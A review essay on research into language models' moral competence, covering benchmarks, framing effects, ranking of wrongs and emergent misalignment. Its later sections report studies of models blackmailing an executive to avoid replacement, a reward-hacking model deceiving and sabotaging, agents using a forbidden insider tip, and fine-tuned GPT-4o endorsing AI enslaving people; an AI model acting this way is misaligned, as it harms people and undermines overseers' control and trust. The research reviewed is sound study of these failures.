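Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built a much larger test, MoReBench, in 2025. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 scoring criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and an automated judge checked how many a model's analysis met. Leading models met only around 60 to 75 per cent. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, introduce the test by claiming that language models don't fundamentally understand the values people see in them.

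Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the scores reflect the test more than the models, because nobody writing a short analysis of a dilemma mentions everything relevant to it. They therefore gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the scoring criteria. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the criteria from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, although the same models' analyses had scored only 68 to 72 per cent.

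In a comparison of 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. The models' surplus is less impressive than it sounds, because almost two-thirds of it came from a category that included general advice about framing a dilemma, connecting reasons to conclusions and suggesting practical steps. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own about consequences, harms and benefits, while the models had more about duties and rights, deception, and dignity.

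Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to find criteria that broke the test's instructions by being too specific to one line of argument. They rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria do seem unfair, since they combined several demands. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, so the higher score does not establish that the models reason well.

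The results for small models raise a further doubt about what the test measures. The criteria written by Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models acquire extensive moral knowledge in pretraining. But a checklist about honesty, the people affected and the long-term effects may cover much of what a philosopher would say about almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by scoring the criteria a model wrote for one dilemma against the philosophers' points about another. If those criteria did nearly as well, the test would mostly be measuring whether a model has a good moral vocabulary.

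### Changes that should not matter

Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar, who both worked on the experiments with hidden moral features, have since reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) assume that morally irrelevant additions to a case should not change which facts a model considers morally relevant. They tested eight models using 1,000 cases, inserting an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier conversation before or within each case.

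The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared a model's answers with and without the additions by calculating the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity for each model was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to two unrelated cases. A far weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect at least some failures.

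The additions often changed how many facts the models listed. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, but they admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect a change in moral content. Scoring above the level for unrelated cases is also a modest achievement. It would be more informative to compare the models' scores with the similarity between two answers to exactly the same case.

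These results don't clearly contradict the 2025 experiments. The researchers removed the moral vocabulary from the 2025 cases, but in 2026 they used a dictionary of moral words to select the clearest examples of each moral theme. The added details diluted that vocabulary, but the 2026 cases may still have been easier. The newer models may also be better at identifying what matters. Only a test of old and new models on the same cases could distinguish between the two explanations.

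The findings from Kilov's group conflict more sharply with work by Andrew Shaw and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that irrelevant emotional stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The later experiment reused their emotional stories. But Shaw's group measured judgements, whereas Kilov's measured which facts the models listed as relevant. Both could be right, because a model could list the same facts each time and still weigh them differently.

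### Rewording a decision

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested decisions rather than lists. They gave nine models simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where chemicals have begun to leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. They thought either choice was defensible, so they scored only whether a model's choices formed a coherent pattern, using four conditions:

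- Stability requires that a change of wording does not change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity requires that, as the stakes rise, the model acts more and more often, less and less often, or equally often. It must not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness requires that the model's choice is not close to a coin toss. If *p* is the share of runs in which it acts, the score at each level of stakes is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when *p* is 0.5, 0.64 when *p* is 0.9, and 1 when the model always or never acts.
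- Pareto viability requires that the model takes an option once everyone affected prefers it and the relevant authority permits it. If *c* is the share of correct choices in such runs, the score is 2*c* − 1, so guessing earns 0.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios, and average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. We would not say that an adult was responding to reasons if their decision depended that heavily on the wording.

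Yet the same model responded sensibly to a change that did matter. In another scenario, it had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. It recommended the plan in 96 per cent of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2 per cent when it was half her monthly pension. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. The models therefore tended to respond to the stakes in an orderly way, but the wording could have just as large an effect.

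Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that could be aligned with human values. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three scenarios, which they chose because reasonable people could decide them either way. They did not test people, who might also have wavered. Their scoring also rewards rigid habits, as they acknowledge. Llama 3.3 scored perfectly on the chemical leak, where several of the smaller models did what the engineer asked regardless of the stakes. A well-trained dog could satisfy stability, monotonicity and decisiveness by always doing the same thing. Only Pareto viability tests whether a model can drop a habit when the reason for it no longer applies.

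### Ranking wrongs

Wasson and colleagues asked whether models can consistently judge one kind of wrong to be worse than another. If a model treats disloyalty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disrespect, it should treat disloyalty as worse than disrespect. Without this property, called transitivity, the wrongs cannot be ranked from worst to least bad.

The researchers used seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, violations of liberty and violations of sanctity. These form 21 pairs. For each pair, the researchers had five models choose which of two short examples was morally worse, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They did this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

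In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking could explain the model's favoured choice in every pair. The model followed such a ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair in only eight sets. Only 13 sets fitted the looser idea that a model might draw on several rankings, as a person's priorities might change with their mood. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

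Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven things can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but there are 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices among 21 pairs, so a model that chose at random from each pair would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 sets. But a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from moral priorities. A model that always chose whichever example came first could also produce one, if the researchers had listed the pairs in a suitable order.

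Comparing the two orders is therefore more revealing. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the examples changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as worst before the swap and second from the bottom after it. Averaging each model's answers hid these changes. The averages gave four of the five models neat and very similar rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Other research that reports only averages may have made models look more consistent than they are.

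These results are better evidence of how well the models weigh wrongs than of how well they recognise them. A person can know that betraying a friend and insulting a judge are both wrong without having a settled view on which is worse. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "worse than" is always transitive. The researchers also had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because their method required the answer to be the first token. Models that reason first might do better.

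None of these experiments included the newest systems, as the table shows.

| Research | Models | Superseded by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 | All six |
| Zhu and Lazar, comparison of scoring criteria | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small models | All seven |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super, Gemma 4 31B | At least five of the eight |
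| Libert and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 3.3 | At least six of the nine |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick | All five |

The difference between recognising moral considerations and weighing them explains much of the apparent conflict. The favourable results concern which considerations models can list when asked about a written case. The unfavourable results from 2026 mostly concern which option the models then choose. Only the 2025 experiments found a weakness in noticing what matters, and they used the oldest models and the cases with the least moral vocabulary.

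### From bad code to other wrongs

Researchers can also investigate what a model has learned by training it to do one kind of wrong and seeing what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained no moral discussion. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selection of eight questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or otherwise clearly misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

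In another experiment, the user in each example said he needed insecure code for a computer security lesson. The model learned to write the same flawed code, but its other answers stayed normal.

If the landlady rewarded her dog for taking sausages from the low table, the dog would not start committing unrelated kinds of wrongs. The model's bad behaviour did spread to wrongs that looked nothing like the training, but it did not spread when the same code had a harmless purpose. The model therefore passed something like the tests of a new surface and a harmless look-alike, though by behaving worse rather than better. This is some of the best evidence that language models represent something abstract about wrongdoing, but it also shows that representing wrongdoing does not make them avoid it.

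In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered a less flattering explanation. They looked inside models that had changed in this way and found a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. The models gave more bad answers when the researchers strengthened this pattern and fewer when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. On this account, the model had started to imitate the sort of character who would write careless code and support tyranny, rather than concluding that both are wrong.

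That may be right, but to imitate a villain in new situations the model still has to identify what a villain would do, and villains' acts don't all look alike either. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider effects mostly disappeared. The spread again depended on whether the act counted as wrong in its context. The evidence has limits, since most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions remained acceptable and the effect was weaker in other models that Betley and colleagues tried.

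### Moral talk and conduct

A model can also correctly describe an act as wrong and then do it. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic reported simulations in which models from several companies blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and some wrote beforehand that this would be unethical. In 2026 Libert and colleagues reran an older simulation in which an agent trading shares receives an inside tip it is not allowed to use. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never used the tip, but Mistral Small 3.2 used it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5 to 53 per cent as the researchers increased the randomness of its output.

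In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, models that behave like this seem better at recognising reasons than at reacting to them. This does not count against their moral intelligence, just as theft does not count against the moral intelligence of an adult who knows that stealing is wrong. But even if a developer finds that a model gives excellent moral advice, the developer still has to test what the model does with access to a trading account.

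### Competing verdicts

May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His main reason is that good answers are not enough to establish moral competence, and researchers do not yet have the right tests for it. This supports withholding judgement but does not show that the systems lack moral competence.

Libert and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the instability they found. A model might have a settled way of responding to moral considerations, which competing objectives and surface wording disturb, as tiredness disturbs an adult's judgement. Or it might have no settled way of responding and just react to surface wording. They think their results fit both. The spread of bad behaviour from writing bad code to other wrongs fits the first explanation somewhat better, because it suggests that something general connects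 a model's responses to very different cases.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, are more positive. They think leading models already have considerable normative competence and can find the morally relevant features of new cases, combine them into reasoned judgements, and govern their behaviour by long and complex statements of principle. They also think models do this more consistently than typical people when the framing changes. The results from Libert's and Wasson's groups count against that last claim, at least for decisions between competing considerations, but neither group compared the models directly with people.

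Howells-Whitaker and Lazar nevertheless deny that current systems have a capacity for a sense of justice, which John Rawls defined as the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice, and normally to be moved by an effective desire to act from them. Someone who keeps to fair terms only while it suits him lacks this capacity. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it depends on how reliable the commitment is, not how it feels. A being without sentience could therefore have it if it kept to the principles across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which it would gain by breaking them. They think the capacity must also last over time, and doubt that current models can support it, even with added memory and tools. Developers would probably have to build it deliberately.

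A critic could object that this treats very reliable conformity to a principle as if it were acting from that principle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that we cannot inspect other people's motives either, and that a machine is easier to test because researchers can put it through thousands of situations and examine its internal workings. They concede that a machine might recognise a test and behave differently. Betley's experiment counts against current models by their own standard of reliability, since training on a few thousand examples of flawed code was enough to weaken GPT-4o's commitments on matters unrelated to programming.

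The sense of justice requires more than moral intelligence does. A better test of moral intelligence alone would resemble Priya's situation, since nobody had asked her a moral question when she found the theft. A researcher could give a model a café's payroll files and ask it only to tidy up the formatting. In one version, the manager would have cut half an hour from every shift, and in another, the contracts would provide for an unpaid break. If the model raised the matter only in the first version, and made similar distinctions with wrongs that its training text had never described, it would be hard to dismiss its moral intelligence as mere imitation.
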